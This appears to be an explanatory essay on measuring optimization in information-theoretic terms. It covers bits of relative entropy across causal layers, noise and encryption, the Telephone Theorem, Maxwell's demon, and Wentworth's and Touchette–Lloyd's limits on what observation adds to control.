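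Screening off isn't always necessary to keep the bits from growing. Another commenter pointed out that a chain is not equivalent to a network in which M₀ and M₂ both affect M₁. Suppose a lamp (M₁) lights only when two switches (M₀ and M₂) are both on. If we know the lamp is off, learning the state of one switch gives us information about the other, so the lamp doesn't screen off the second switch from the first. But an optimizer that controls only the first switch applies zero bits to the second, so the bits still don't grow.

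The order of the layers also doesn't affect the main limit, which compares a distant variable directly with the optimizer's outputs. That comparison requires only that the variable depend on the outputs in the same way in both cases. In the critic's chain, the doors have one bit and the lamps two, both fewer than the three at the buttons.

The critic also doubted that one fixed network could describe the world. Whether a bacterium divides may depend on what the optimizer does, and an optimizer might change another agent's inner workings and so change how it reacts. We can sometimes deal with such cases by including more in a layer. If the layer includes the agent's inner workings as a variable, the rule that determines its reaction from those workings can stay the same. For the bacterium, the layer would have to describe the matter in a region instead of having one variable for each organism.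 The critic considered these questions very difficult, and layers are certainly much easier to draw for buttons and lamps than for a party.

Bits of optimization can also seem to grow with distance when the optimizer observes its surroundings. Suppose a player sees how a coin has landed and sets a switch to match it, and a lamp lights if the two agree. Without the player, someone sets the switch at random. The switch is up half of the time in both cases, so its relative entropy is zero, but the probability that the lamp is on rises from 1/2 to 1, which is one bit. The switch alone doesn't determine the lamp's chances, because the coin affects both the player and the lamp. A proper first layer therefore contains both the switch and the coin. Their four combinations are equally likely without the player and only two are possible with the player, so this layer already has one bit of relative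 entropy.

The limit for the online game still holds if the player watches the screen. Random play produces every sequence of inputs with the same probability, whatever happens in the game, so it will match the player's responses with probability 2^(−36,000,000). The same limit applies to the hidden coin, since a single binary input can at most double the chance that the lamp is on.

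## Whether optimization is destroyed, degraded or dispersed

The theorem limits how many bits can reach a distant layer but doesn't determine what happens to the rest. When a person holds down the button with the faulty wire, 0.81 bits are missing at the lamp. They may have been destroyed, or they may be in variables that nobody is measuring. The answer depends on the process connecting the layers and on which variables we count.

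### Noise, erasure and reversible change

Noise wears bits away gradually. Suppose an optimizer sets a switch to 1, and that without the optimizer the switch would be equally likely to be at 0 or 1. A row of relays copies the value along, and each relay passes on the wrong value 10% of the time. A relay therefore multiplies the difference between the chances of 1 and 0 by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After n relays, the probability of a 1 is

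p = ½(1 + 0.8ⁿ).

Without the optimizer, this probability is 1/2 at every relay. The relative entropy is therefore 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a variable that equals 1 with probability p.

| Relays | Probability of a 1 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.008 |

When p is close to ½, the relative entropy is nearly proportional to the square of p − ½, so each further relay keeps about 64% of the remaining bits. The number of bits gets very small but never reaches zero.

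Erasure removes all the optimization in one step. If someone sets one of the relays to 0 whatever its input, that relay is at 0 with or without the optimizer. The two distributions are then the same, so the relative entropy is zero at that relay and every later one. The relay's entropy is also zero, so the loss does not come from uncertainty about the relay's state.

A reversible change loses no optimization. Suppose a rule moves the marble from whichever of the box's 16 slots it is in to another slot, and no two slots share a destination. Each slot's actual and reference probabilities move to its destination together, so the formula for relative entropy has the same terms in a different order, and its value stays the same. If tilting the box had put the marble in one of the four lower slots, the optimization would still measure two bits after the move.

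However, these two bits may be useless to the person who tilted the box. The rule might send only one of the four lower slots to a slot on the lower side. The marble then has a one-in-four chance of ending up there, the same as without any tilt. The two bits are lost if we record only which side the marble is on, but remain if we record its exact slot.

### A message and its key

Encryption hides optimization in this way, and decryption restores it. Suppose a one-bit message would be equally likely to be 0 or 1, but an optimizer sets it to 1. The sender tosses a fair coin to choose a key, also 0 or 1, and transmits the exclusive-or of the message and the key, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The receiver has a copy of the key and recovers the message by taking the exclusive-or of the key and the transmitted bit.

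| Variables | Bits |
|---|---|
| Original message | 1 |
| Transmitted signal alone | 0 |
| Key alone | 0 |
| Signal and key together | 1 |
| Decoded message | 1 |

The signal alone has zero bits of optimization because it is 1 half of the time whether or not the optimizer fixes the message. The key alone also has zero bits because it is a coin toss in either case. Together they have one bit, because they have four equally likely combinations without the optimizer and only two with it. The optimizer rules out the other two by setting the message to 1, which means that the signal and the key must differ.

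Someone who watches only the wire will count one bit, then zero, then one again at the far end. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to complete layers. The signal isn't one, because the key also connects the sender to the receiver. Whenever the number of bits rises from one variable to the next, something outside those variables must have carried bits past them.

If the receiver loses the key, the decoded message is a guess and has zero bits. If the receiver's copy of the key is wrong 10% of the time, the decoded message has 0.53 bits, the same as after one noisy relay. The two cases match because the noise acts like a key that nobody recorded. We can write the relay's output as the exclusive-or of its input and a noise variable that is 1 with probability 0.1. The output alone has 0.53 bits and the noise alone has none, but together they have one full bit, so the missing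 0.47 bits are in the relationship between the output and the noise.

Erasing a bit from one place can also move it to another. A reversible process can clear a relay by swapping its value with that of a blank relay elsewhere. The first relay is then always at 0, and the second has the bit. The process can't just set the first relay to 0, because then two different starting states would lead to the same result.

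If the laws of physics are reversible and we count every variable, any optimization lost in one place must turn up in others. But if we count only the relays, the loss is real, because we can't recover the bits from the relays alone.

Dispersed bits may be impossible to recover in practice. Suppose a one-bit message travelling through the air is combined by exclusive-or with 100 independent random bits, one for each of 100 molecules. Someone who knows 99 of those bits exactly but nothing about the last recovers none of the message. Someone who knows all 100, but with a 1% chance of error in each, recovers about 0.013 bits.

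### A thermostat against another optimizer

Bits can also disappear because another optimizer is working against them. Suppose a thermostat removes 10% of a room's deviation from the target temperature at each step, while draughts and weather add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If x is the deviation, then

new x = 0.9x + noise.

After the thermostat has been running for a long time, x follows a bell curve whose width no longer changes. Multiplying x by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.81, and the noise adds 0.25, so the steady variance v satisfies v = 0.81v + 0.25. Therefore v = 0.25/0.19, or about 1.32, and the standard deviation is about 1.15 degrees. We can use this curve as the reference distribution.

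Now somebody makes the room 4 degrees warmer. This shifts the curve without changing its width, so the relative entropy is 4²/(2v) = 6.08 nats, or 8.8 bits. From then on, the thermostat treats the pushed room as it would any other. The gap between the actual and reference averages shrinks to 4 × 0.9ᵗ after t steps, and both curves keep the same width. The relative entropy depends on the square of the gap, so

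bits with the thermostat working = 8.8 × 0.81ᵗ.

To find out how much of this loss comes from the thermostat's response, we can freeze the thermostat so that its heating no longer depends on the temperature. The gap then stays at 4 degrees, but the noise accumulates, and the variance of both curves grows to v + 0.25t. Since 0.25/v = 0.19, this gives

bits with the thermostat frozen = 8.8 / (1 + 0.19t).

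| Steps | Thermostat working | Thermostat frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.8 |

Noise alone would therefore reduce the push from 8.8 bits to 3.0 in ten steps. With the thermostat working, only 1.1 bits remain. Bostock's sensitivity measure also compares a working region with a frozen one, but it depends only on the gap. The thermostat reduces the gap from 4 degrees to 1.4, which gives a score of 1.5 bits.

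The thermostat lowers the relative entropy by narrowing the gap, which removes evidence of the push, but raises it by stopping the noise from accumulating, which makes the remaining gap easier to detect. If the temperature varied as widely as it does with the frozen thermostat, a gap of 1.4 degrees would amount to only 0.37 bits.

Some of the bits that leave the room go into the thermostat's records. Suppose a meter records the thermostat's total heating minus its total cooling, in degrees. After ten steps, the push has lowered the average reading by 2.6 degrees, and the reading has a standard deviation of 0.98. That is 5.1 bits, far more than the 1.1 left in the room. The room and the meter together have 5.6 bits, less than the sum because they partly repeat the same evidence. If the thermostat also logs every temperature it measures, the first entry after the push still has all 8.8 bits.

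The theorem allows for all this because the thermostat works by the same rule with or without the push, so it counts as part of the environment. However, in the picture behind the theorem, influence flows one way, from an optimizer to a distant target. A commenter on Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* objected that the post leaves out long paths that go from an agent to the environment, back to the agent and out again, which are one of the harder parts of agency. Wentworth agreed that models of agency need interaction in both directions and thought it would be easy to add.

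### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is about what information remains after many layers. He named it after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. By the end the words are usually unrecognizable, but a listener might still guess roughly how long the message was.

Wentworth measures how many bits of information each layer contains about the original message. By the data-processing inequality, this mutual information can't rise from one layer to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each further layer can remove only a tiny amount. In the long run, therefore, information is either lost or passed almost perfectly from layer to layer.

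The same reasoning applies to relative entropy, which also can't rise or become negative. This limits how many layers can lose at least a given amount. If an optimizer's outputs have one bit of relative entropy, at most 100 later layers can each lose 0.01 bits or more, because together they can't lose more than one bit.

The argument has three conditions:

- The layers must form a Markov chain, as nested Markov blankets do.
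- The amount of information at the start must be finite.
- The conclusion applies in the limit of infinitely many layers, and the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough in practice.

The last condition matters because "almost perfectly" has to mean with fewer and fewer errors as the chain goes on. If each relay makes a mistake once in 10,000 times, a one-bit setting loses little at any single relay, but it falls to 0.99 bits after ten relays, 0.56 after 1,000 and 0.013 after 10,000.

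Wentworth also says that if no information about the original message is lost between two successive layers, some function of the first layer must always equal some function of the second, and this shared value must contain all the information the layers have about the message. He calls this equality a deterministic constraint. In the whispering game, the shared value could be the length of the message, if every player always passed on a message as long as the one they heard.

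*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves this for variables with finitely many values, and also proves the converse. The function can be the probability distribution over original messages that someone would infer from the layer. If two layers always lead to the same inferences about the original message, no information about it has been lost between them.

In Wentworth's example of a sealed box of gas, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Chaotic collisions amplify quantum uncertainty, so the details of the molecules' positions soon stop being useful for predicting the gas's distant future. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay fixed, and these are the quantities physicists use to describe a gas. An optimizer trying to affect the gas far in the future would therefore do better to heat the box than to arrange its molecules.

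The gas example depends on the quantum uncertainty. If the molecules followed exact, reversible classical laws in a perfectly sealed box, each complete snapshot would determine all the others, so no bits would ever be lost. The theorem would still be true, because, as *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* points out, it also applies to chains that preserve everything. The overview criticizes Wentworth for citing the theorem as proof that distant things interact through a small summary, because the theorem sets no limit on the summary's size.

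In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik, Leon and Lawrence prove a more general version of the theorem for discrete or continuous variables. They separately explain why most information doesn't travel far. Physical interactions are local, so an influence must pass through many layers, and at each layer it mixes with variables that nobody is tracking. Chaos speeds this up. In their example, a mouse fleeing from a cat needs to track where the cat is going but not how each of its hairs moves, because noise soon obscures the effects of the hairs. Noise from untracked variables is the same as exclusive-or with a lost key, so they are explaining dispersal.

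### Copies that survive

Information can survive indefinitely even if no two layers ever agree exactly. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an old one and throws the old one away. They then cut two copies of each new string, and so on. Each copy has its own small error.

Suppose an optimizer makes the original string 3 cm longer than it would have been on average, that the original's length varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that each copy adds an error of the same size. The optimizer's shift amounts to 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits. After ten generations, any single string has accumulated ten errors, so its variance is 11 and it has only 0.59 bits. But there are now 1,024 strings, and averaging them cancels most of the errors. Each generation adds half as much variance to the average as the one before:

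1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … < 1.

The variance of the average therefore stays below 2, and all the strings together have more than 3.2 bits, however long the copying continues.

Copying and encryption both spread optimization over several variables. Losing a few of the 1,024 strings removes little of it, but losing the key to an encrypted message removes all of it. The average length of the strings never exactly matches the average in the next generation, but the difference shrinks towards zero. This is enough for information to survive, so summaries of the theorem that require exact constraints are wrong.

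One commenter called the theorem's mathematics "pretty tautological". On this reading, it amounts to two facts: to predict the first layer from a later one, you need only the probabilities that the later one implies, and these probabilities must eventually settle down because uncertainty can't keep growing forever. The commenter also noted that the theorem follows information about one fixed starting layer. It therefore doesn't show that the same summary of a nearby object is enough to predict many different distant things.

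The first criticism is fair, but a simple fact can still be useful. The theorem implies that an optimizer whose target is enough layers away has to rely on either something the environment preserves, such as total energy, or something copied many times over.

Preserving information doesn't guarantee that anything gets optimized. A commenter on *Optimization at a Distance* contrasts a rock, whose effects on its surroundings die out, with a laser that sends the text of the Bible into space. The beam may keep its information intact for as long as it travels and never hit anything. The commenter leans towards counting this as optimization, since the beam determines its own future state. By the relative-entropy measure, the laser certainly puts many bits into the light, but none into any planet the beam misses.

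### Where the entropy goes

Daniel C's 2025 post *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* makes the clearest case against local destruction. It starts from the same picture as Flint's definition, which can't apply to the exact state of the whole universe if the laws of physics are reversible. An optimizer can reduce the entropy of a subsystem, but that entropy has to go somewhere else.

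Daniel C describes three ways to do so:

- The optimizer can release waste heat, which increases the entropy of the environment.
- It can measure the subsystem and store the result, which increases the entropy of its own memory.
- It can use information about the subsystem that it already has, in which case no entropy needs to increase anywhere.

Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a small door between two halves of a box of gas, works in the second way. It lets molecules pass only to the right, until all of them are there. Someone who then looks at a molecule can't tell which side it came from. Reversibility means that this information must still exist, and it can only be in the demon's memory.

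The same applies when two optimizers compete. Suppose a box contains a single molecule that is equally likely to be on either side, and a first optimizer puts it on the left. The molecule's position then has one bit of optimization. The demon, acting as the second optimizer, measures the position, stores the result, and makes sure the molecule ends up on the right. The molecule ends up there whether or not the first optimizer acted, so its position has zero bits from the first optimizer. But the demon's memory now always contains "left", which would have had a probability of 1/2 without the first optimizer. The first optimizer's bit has moved from the molecule to the memory, just as the push on the room moved into the thermostat's log.

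A coin and an accurate record of how it landed illustrate the third way. Each has one bit of entropy, but together they also have only one bit, because they always agree. If someone turns the coin over whenever the record contains "tails", the coin always ends up heads. Its entropy has fallen to zero, the record hasn't changed, and the total is still one bit. This is the same operation as decoding a message with a key.

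The post also derives the second law for coarse-grained descriptions. A microstate is an exact physical state, and a macrostate is a group of microstates that we don't distinguish. The probability of going from one macrostate to another is the share of the first one's microstates that end up in the second. Daniel C assumes that these probabilities define a Markov process and uses a stationary measure π, which a step of the process leaves unchanged. If p(x) is the probability of macrostate x, the entropy of being in x is

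log₂(π(x)/p(x)).

Averaged over all macrostates, this is minus the relative entropy between p and π. The relative entropy can't rise, so the average entropy can't fall. In this description the loss is permanent, because a macrostate no longer contains the details needed to reverse it.

### Memory as capacity

This entropy depends on a probability distribution, and therefore on what somebody believes. Daniel C objects that an observer's beliefs can't change how much work a demon can do. If its memory holds 1,000 bits and it has filled 400 of them with random measurements, it has room for 600 more, whatever anyone believes about the contents.

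He therefore turns to algorithmic entropy, from Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter's *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023). The paper gives each coarse-grained state a binary description. If all these states have equal measure, a state's entropy is the Kolmogorov complexity of its description, which Altair also considered. Daniel C cites Ebtekar and Hutter's argument that the choice of programming language makes little difference for realistic computers. Algorithmic entropy has its own second law, under which a large decrease is improbable but not impossible.

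Under this definition, the demon's remaining capacity depends on whether it can compress its memory. If the 400 stored bits alternate between 0 and 1, a short program can replace them and free nearly all of the space. If they have no pattern, the demon can't make room without getting rid of information. Compressing waste heat before releasing it would similarly reduce the entropy that the environment has to absorb.

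This also answers the worry about an observer who knows everything. When someone learns the contents of the demon's memory, the demon seems to gain capacity merely because a belief has changed. Daniel C points out that the new belief is a physical record in the observer's brain. The observer could use that record to clear the demon's memory in the third way, so the extra capacity is real, but it belongs to the observer and the demon together.

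Whether optimization can be destroyed also depends on whether states are exact or coarse-grained. Daniel C warns that waste heat must be compressed before it mixes with the environment, because mixing destroys the patterns that make compression possible. This is true of macrostates, whose random transitions keep adding incompressible bits, but not of the exact state of a sealed system that follows a computable, deterministic law. A program that contains the starting state, the law and the number of steps can print the resulting state, and specifying a million steps takes only about 20 bits. The pattern is still there, but finding it from the mixed gas would require measuring every molecule exactly and running the law backwards.

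## How small inputs can have large distant effects

A short message can change the world a great deal, which seems to contradict the theorem that bits of optimization can't grow from one layer to the next. A commenter on Wentworth's theorem imagines someone sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where the code starts a superintelligent AI that optimizes every aspect of the world.

Suppose the code is 1,000 bits long and that, without the sender, the server would receive 1,000 random bits. As in the online game, random input could produce the same result, here with a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). The transformed world therefore can't score more than 1,000 bits, however much has changed.

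A commenter on *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), a post by the forum user dr s, describes a button that opens or closes many doors at once. Suppose there are 1,000 doors and that, without the optimizer, the button is down half of the time. Holding it down scores one bit at the button and one bit at the doors, because the doors are always either all open or all closed. If the doors had been independent, each open half of the time, opening them all would have scored 1,000 bits. The person who wired them to one button had already done 999 bits of optimization by leaving only two possible arrangements.

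Wentworth agrees that the sender of the code needs few bits, but points out that choosing the AI's goal takes more. Suppose another 100 bits in the program set the goal, and each setting leads to a different world. A sender who knows only the first 1,000 bits has to leave the goal to chance, and gets any particular world with probability 2^(−100). To guarantee a particular world, the sender needs all 1,100 bits.

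The AI also does a lot of optimizing, but we count that as part of the environment, as we did with the thermostat's response to a push. We could measure the AI's contribution by using a different reference distribution, such as the outcomes we would expect if a server received the code but never ran it. The transformed world might be almost impossible under that distribution, so the AI's score could be very large.

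### Why file size is not relative entropy

The commenter who proposed the junk-removing program also described two other programs that seem to have more effect later than immediately. The first fails to compress a file, and a later program succeeds. The second copies a file's contents twenty times, and a later program compresses the result to almost the size it would have been without the copies.

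File size is a poor measure of optimization, as the example of the file containing only "0" showed. Lossless compression can shrink a file, but it leaves relative entropy unchanged because each file has its own compressed version, which makes the change reversible.

If the first program fails to compress the file and leaves it unchanged, the relative entropy is zero both before and after the second program runs. The second program shrinks the file, but the commenter recognized that it would have done so without the first.

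In the copying case, the commenter scored the first step as a negative number of bits and the final result as zero, which looks like a rise. But relative entropy is never negative. It is infinite after the copying if files with twenty repeats never occur in the reference case, and it stays infinite after lossless compression because the repeated file and the original compress to different files. If the later program deletes the repeats instead, both cases end with the same file and the relative entropy falls to zero.

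### What one bit of observation can unlock

An optimizer that looks before it acts can often do better than one that doesn't. Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can add. His setup has four variables:

- G is a goal, which somebody chooses at random.
- O is what the optimizer observes, and is independent of G.
- A is the optimizer's action, which can depend on G and O.
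- Y is the outcome, which depends on A and O, and perhaps on chance.

The number of bits of optimization is the mutual information I(G;Y) between the goal G and the outcome Y under the best strategy. This is how many bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. The equivalent quantity for a telephone line is its capacity. In this analogy, G is the message, A is the signal, and O is noise that the sender may be able to see but the receiver can't.

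Capacity measures how many different targets an optimizer can choose between, which makes it different from relative entropy. A machine that always turns on a lamp may score one bit of relative entropy, but its capacity is zero because the lamp ends up on whatever anyone's goal was.

The earlier example of the coin, switch and lamp is the simplest case. The lamp lights if the switch matches a fair coin. If the player can't see the coin, the lamp is on half the time however they set the switch, so their capacity is zero. If they can see the coin, they can turn the lamp on or off as they like, so their capacity is one bit. Observing one bit therefore adds one bit of optimization. Wentworth conjectured that observing k bits could never add more than k bits of optimization.

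Commenters looked for a counterexample, and one suggested a channel that deletes either every 0 or every 1 from a message, where the sender might save a lot of effort by finding out which. But a sender who doesn't know can send N symbols, of which m are 1s and the rest are 0s. The receiver sees either m ones or N − m zeros and can work out m from either, so the sender gains nothing by knowing which symbol the channel deletes.

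Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on other suggestions in the comments. A lock has a random 50-bit password. The action contains a guess at the password and a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome, and otherwise the outcome is 0. An optimizer that has to guess succeeds with probability 2^(−50), so its capacity is about a billionth of a bit. One that has seen the password has a capacity of about a million bits, so observing 50 bits increases capacity by far more than 50 bits.

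A one-bit key is enough to refute the conjecture. Suppose the action contains a guess at the key and an n-bit payload. The outcome is the payload if the guess is right and n random bits if it is wrong. An optimizer that sees the key can choose any of 2ⁿ outcomes, so its capacity is n bits.

An optimizer that guesses gets the payload half of the time and random bits otherwise. If we know the payload, we are still uncertain about the outcome. It takes about one bit to say whether the outcome is the payload, and half of the time it takes another n bits to say what it is instead. The capacity is therefore

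n − (1 + n/2) = n/2 − 1,

to a very close approximation when n is large. With a 1,000-bit payload, seeing the key raises the capacity from 499 bits to 1,000. A larger payload makes the gain larger, so there is no fixed limit on what one observed bit can add.

The gain is still limited by what the optimizer could do without observing anything. Wentworth expected that one bit of observation could roughly double the number of bits, with a small extra term to allow for the coin and switch. For a fair one-bit key we can prove this. Let B be the capacity of an optimizer that can't see the key. It could act as if the key were 0, which is right half of the time. An onlooker who knew the key would then learn at least half as much about the goal, on average, as the best strategy conveys when the key really is 0. Hiding the key from the onlooker costs at most one bit. Half of the best capacity for key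 0 is therefore at most B + 1, and the same is true for key 1. An optimizer that sees the key can't do better than the sum of these two halves, so

capacity with the key ≤ 2B + 2.

The lock reaches this limit, since twice n/2 − 1, plus 2, is n.

With the 50-bit password, each bit learned doubles the chance of a correct guess. The first bit adds only about a billionth of a bit of capacity. Someone who knows 49 bits has an even chance of opening the lock, and learning the last bit adds half a million bits of capacity.

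### Why the theorem still holds

The lock is consistent with the theorem about layers, because the first layer has to contain the key, the guess and the payload, just as the coin and the switch had to be counted together.

Take a 1,000-bit payload and suppose that without the optimizer both the guess and the payload are random. The key, guess and payload then have 2^1,002 equally likely combinations. An optimizer that wants one particular outcome always sends the same payload. If it can't see the key, it always guesses 0. If it can, its guess always matches. Either way, only two combinations remain, one for each value of the key, which gives 1,001 bits of relative entropy:

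| Optimizer | Key, guess and payload together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 0 | 1,001 | about 499 |
| Sees the key | 1,001 | 1,000 |

Seeing the key prevents the lock from replacing the payload with noise, so almost all of the bits reach the outcome instead of about half. It doesn't add any bits to the first layer.

This also means observation can't raise capacity above the number of bits in the action. Even an onlooker who knew the key could learn about the goal only from the optimizer's action. A switch with two positions can select between at most two outcomes, however much someone finds out about the coin.

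### Counting knowledge of the mechanism

Wentworth's calculation assumes the optimizer already knows how the lock works. dr s found this unsatisfying and set out to disprove the counterexample by also counting the bits needed to describe the mechanism.

In dr s's model, the world is a tape of N bits, and a fixed sequence of reversible instructions changes it. The actor sets the bits in one region, observes a second, and wants to control a third, the target. Two more regions, one all 0s and the other all 1s, serve as fuel.

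A reversible lock can't overwrite the target with a payload bit, so it has to swap the two. Suppose the only available instruction swaps two bits if a third bit is 1. The lock then needs a pair of fuel bits that starts as 0 and 1. It swaps this pair if the key is 1, and swaps it again if the guess is 1. When the key and guess match, the pair has been swapped twice or not at all, so the second fuel bit is still 1. The lock then uses the instruction a third time, to swap the payload and the target if that fuel bit is 1. Afterwards, someone who doesn't know whether the key and guess matched can't tell which fuel bit is 0 and which is 1, so they can't use the pair as fuel again.

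Describing an instruction means specifying three places on the tape. On a tape of a million bits, each place takes 20 bits to specify, so the three instructions take 180 bits to describe, which is a lot of knowledge to need for controlling a single bit.

A more powerful instruction could swap two bits whenever two others match. The lock would then need no fuel and only one 80-bit instruction for each payload bit, so a 1,000-bit payload would need 80,000 bits of description. When the description is counted in full like this, knowledge of the mechanism always takes more bits than the optimization it makes possible.

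But the full list is unnecessary if it has a pattern. If the payload and the target each occupy consecutive places, a loop that repeats the instruction 1,000 times takes only about 90 bits to describe. The optimizer then gets 1,000 bits of control from a short key and about 90 bits of information on the mechanism. For this reason, dr s doubts that the comparison between knowledge and optimization is a general theorem. Similarly, someone who steals the password to a gaming account can use everything the account owns without knowing the game's source code.

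dr s concludes that even a reversible world sets no hard limit on how much one observed bit can unlock, but that the world must already contain something like a lock. This seems right, and it agrees with the commenter's point about the wired doors. It leaves open how often locks arise without somebody building them. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's question gave the example of the catalyst for the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertilizer. Knowing which catalyst to use takes few bits and allows people to grow huge amounts of food. dr s replied that this is knowledge of a law, which people can use again and again, and that each use also requires knowing what is in the tank.

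Gaps in this knowledge gradually destroy the actor's control. Suppose an actor needs n of the tape's N bits, a fraction u of the instructions is unknown, and each unknown instruction changes one bit at random. After t instructions, the number of bits that the actor can still rely on has fallen to

n × e^(−ut/N).

If 1% of the instructions run on a million-bit tape are unknown, half of the tape's bits are unreliable after about 69 million instructions, even though the tape as a whole hasn't lost any information.

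### The limit on feedback control

A reader pointed Wentworth to the work of Hugo Touchette, who had studied a similar question with Seth Lloyd. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game" and prove that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information. Their theorem limits entropy reduction, which is a different quantity from the one in the similar conjecture that the lock refutes.

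Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's action. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, like earplugs that block the same sounds whatever is playing. A closed-loop controller observes first, like headphones that detect a noise and produce the opposite sound wave. (The comparison comes from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a recent guide to the theorem.) The limit is

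H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest fall in entropy that any open-loop controller can achieve.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove this by considering one action at a time. Suppose we know that the controller took action c. The system's starting state then has the distribution P(X given c), and what follows is the same as if an open-loop controller always took action c on a system with that starting distribution. The entropy can therefore fall by at most ΔH_open. Averaging over the actions gives

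H(X′ given C) ≥ H(X given C) − ΔH_open.

Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) is also at least H(X given C). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the limit, because H(X) − H(X given C) is the mutual information between the system and the action.

The main example is equivalent to a coin that a controller can either leave alone or turn over. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that sees a fair coin and turns over every tail gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. If it misreads the coin 10% of the time, it gathers 0.53 bits and removes 0.53 bits.

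Controllers don't always reach the limit. If the coin already lands heads 90% of the time, the same unreliable controller gathers 0.21 bits, but the coin still ends up heads 90% of the time because the controller's mistakes cancel out its corrections.

### Why the lock does not break this limit

ΔH_open is the best result open-loop control can achieve across all starting distributions, not only the actual one. The later paper states this explicitly, but the 2000 paper's statement of the theorem does not, and neither does *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) when it restates the limit.

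The theorem would be false without this condition. Suppose a machine is in one of 32 states, and entering its current state as a code resets it to state 0. Entering any other code puts it in one of the other 31 states at random. If the machine is equally likely to start in either of two known states, its entropy is one bit. An open-loop controller, which can't see the state, does best by always entering one of the two codes, which leaves 3.48 bits of entropy. A closed-loop controller sees the state and can enter the matching code, which leaves no entropy. Observing one bit has made a difference of 3.48 bits. But if the machine always started in the same state, an open-loop controller could avoid any increase in entropy, so ΔH_open is zero. The closed-loop controller has removed one bit of entropy, which is the most the theorem permits.

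The same condition explains why the lock doesn't violate the limit. Suppose the outcome starts as n random bits, and a correct guess replaces them with the payload. If the key were always 0, an open-loop controller could remove all n bits of entropy, so ΔH_open is n. A controller that sees the key can also remove n bits, which is well within the limit. Wentworth's calculation compares optimizers that face the same random key, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's baseline already includes the full entropy reduction possible with the right key.

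Touchette and Lloyd measure how much less uncertain the system becomes, while Wentworth measures how many different goals the optimizer can serve. For example, a lock that always writes the same message when it opens could remove n bits of entropy but offers almost no choice of outcome.

Replacing entropy with expected utility also fails to make Touchette and Lloyd's limit useful. The average gain in utility can't exceed the gain from the best combination of starting state and action. An open-loop controller achieves that gain if the system always starts in the best state, so the open-loop baseline is already a limit without the information term. For the lock, this means only that seeing the key is no better than having guessed it correctly.

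### What the limit shows about a controller

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses the theorem in reverse. If a system's entropy falls by more than ΔH_open, whatever acted on it must have had information about its state. In the guide's example, a computer picks one of 32 five-bit strings at random and a player enters a string. If they match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible. Extending the guide's calculation to all five bits gives:

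| Bits of the string the player sees | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

The fifth bit removes 2.83 bits of entropy, far more than the first. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total fall in entropy, not the value of each further bit. ΔH_open is one bit here, because a player could always enter 11111 if the computer chose only between 11111 and 00000. When a player who sees four bits reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, we can therefore infer only that they had at least 1.17 bits of information, much less than the four they saw.

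Sometimes the theorem can't be used to show that someone relied on information. Suppose someone wants to go out every day, with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it isn't. They always succeed, so the result is completely predictable. But staying at home every day would be just as predictable, and they could do that without looking at the weather. The result is therefore no more predictable than the open-loop baseline, even though they must have looked outside. This happens because the theorem, like relative entropy, doesn't take into account which result the person wants.

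When a system keeps getting less predictable by itself, a controller has to keep gathering information to offset this. For example, if every available action doubles the range of the system's possible states at each step, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step just to keep the range constant. Touchette and Lloyd derive this kind of requirement for chaotic systems.

The earlier thermostat, which removes 10% of a room's deviation at each step, must also counteract noise. Its correction lowers the entropy of the temperature by log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and the noise then raises it by the same amount. Heating that ignores the temperature only shifts its distribution, so ΔH_open is zero. The thermostat therefore needs at least 0.15 bits of information about the room at every step.

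*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives a similar requirement for control in continuous time. A controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the control stopped. For a broad class of systems, the paper also gives a control method that needs only this minimum rate. The method reverses, in a probabilistic sense, what the system would do if left alone.

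According to *Entropic balance with feedback control* (2025), information terms appear in these second-law limits because the description leaves out the controller's internal state. This fits the example of Maxwell's demon, whose memory fills up as the gas becomes more orderly.
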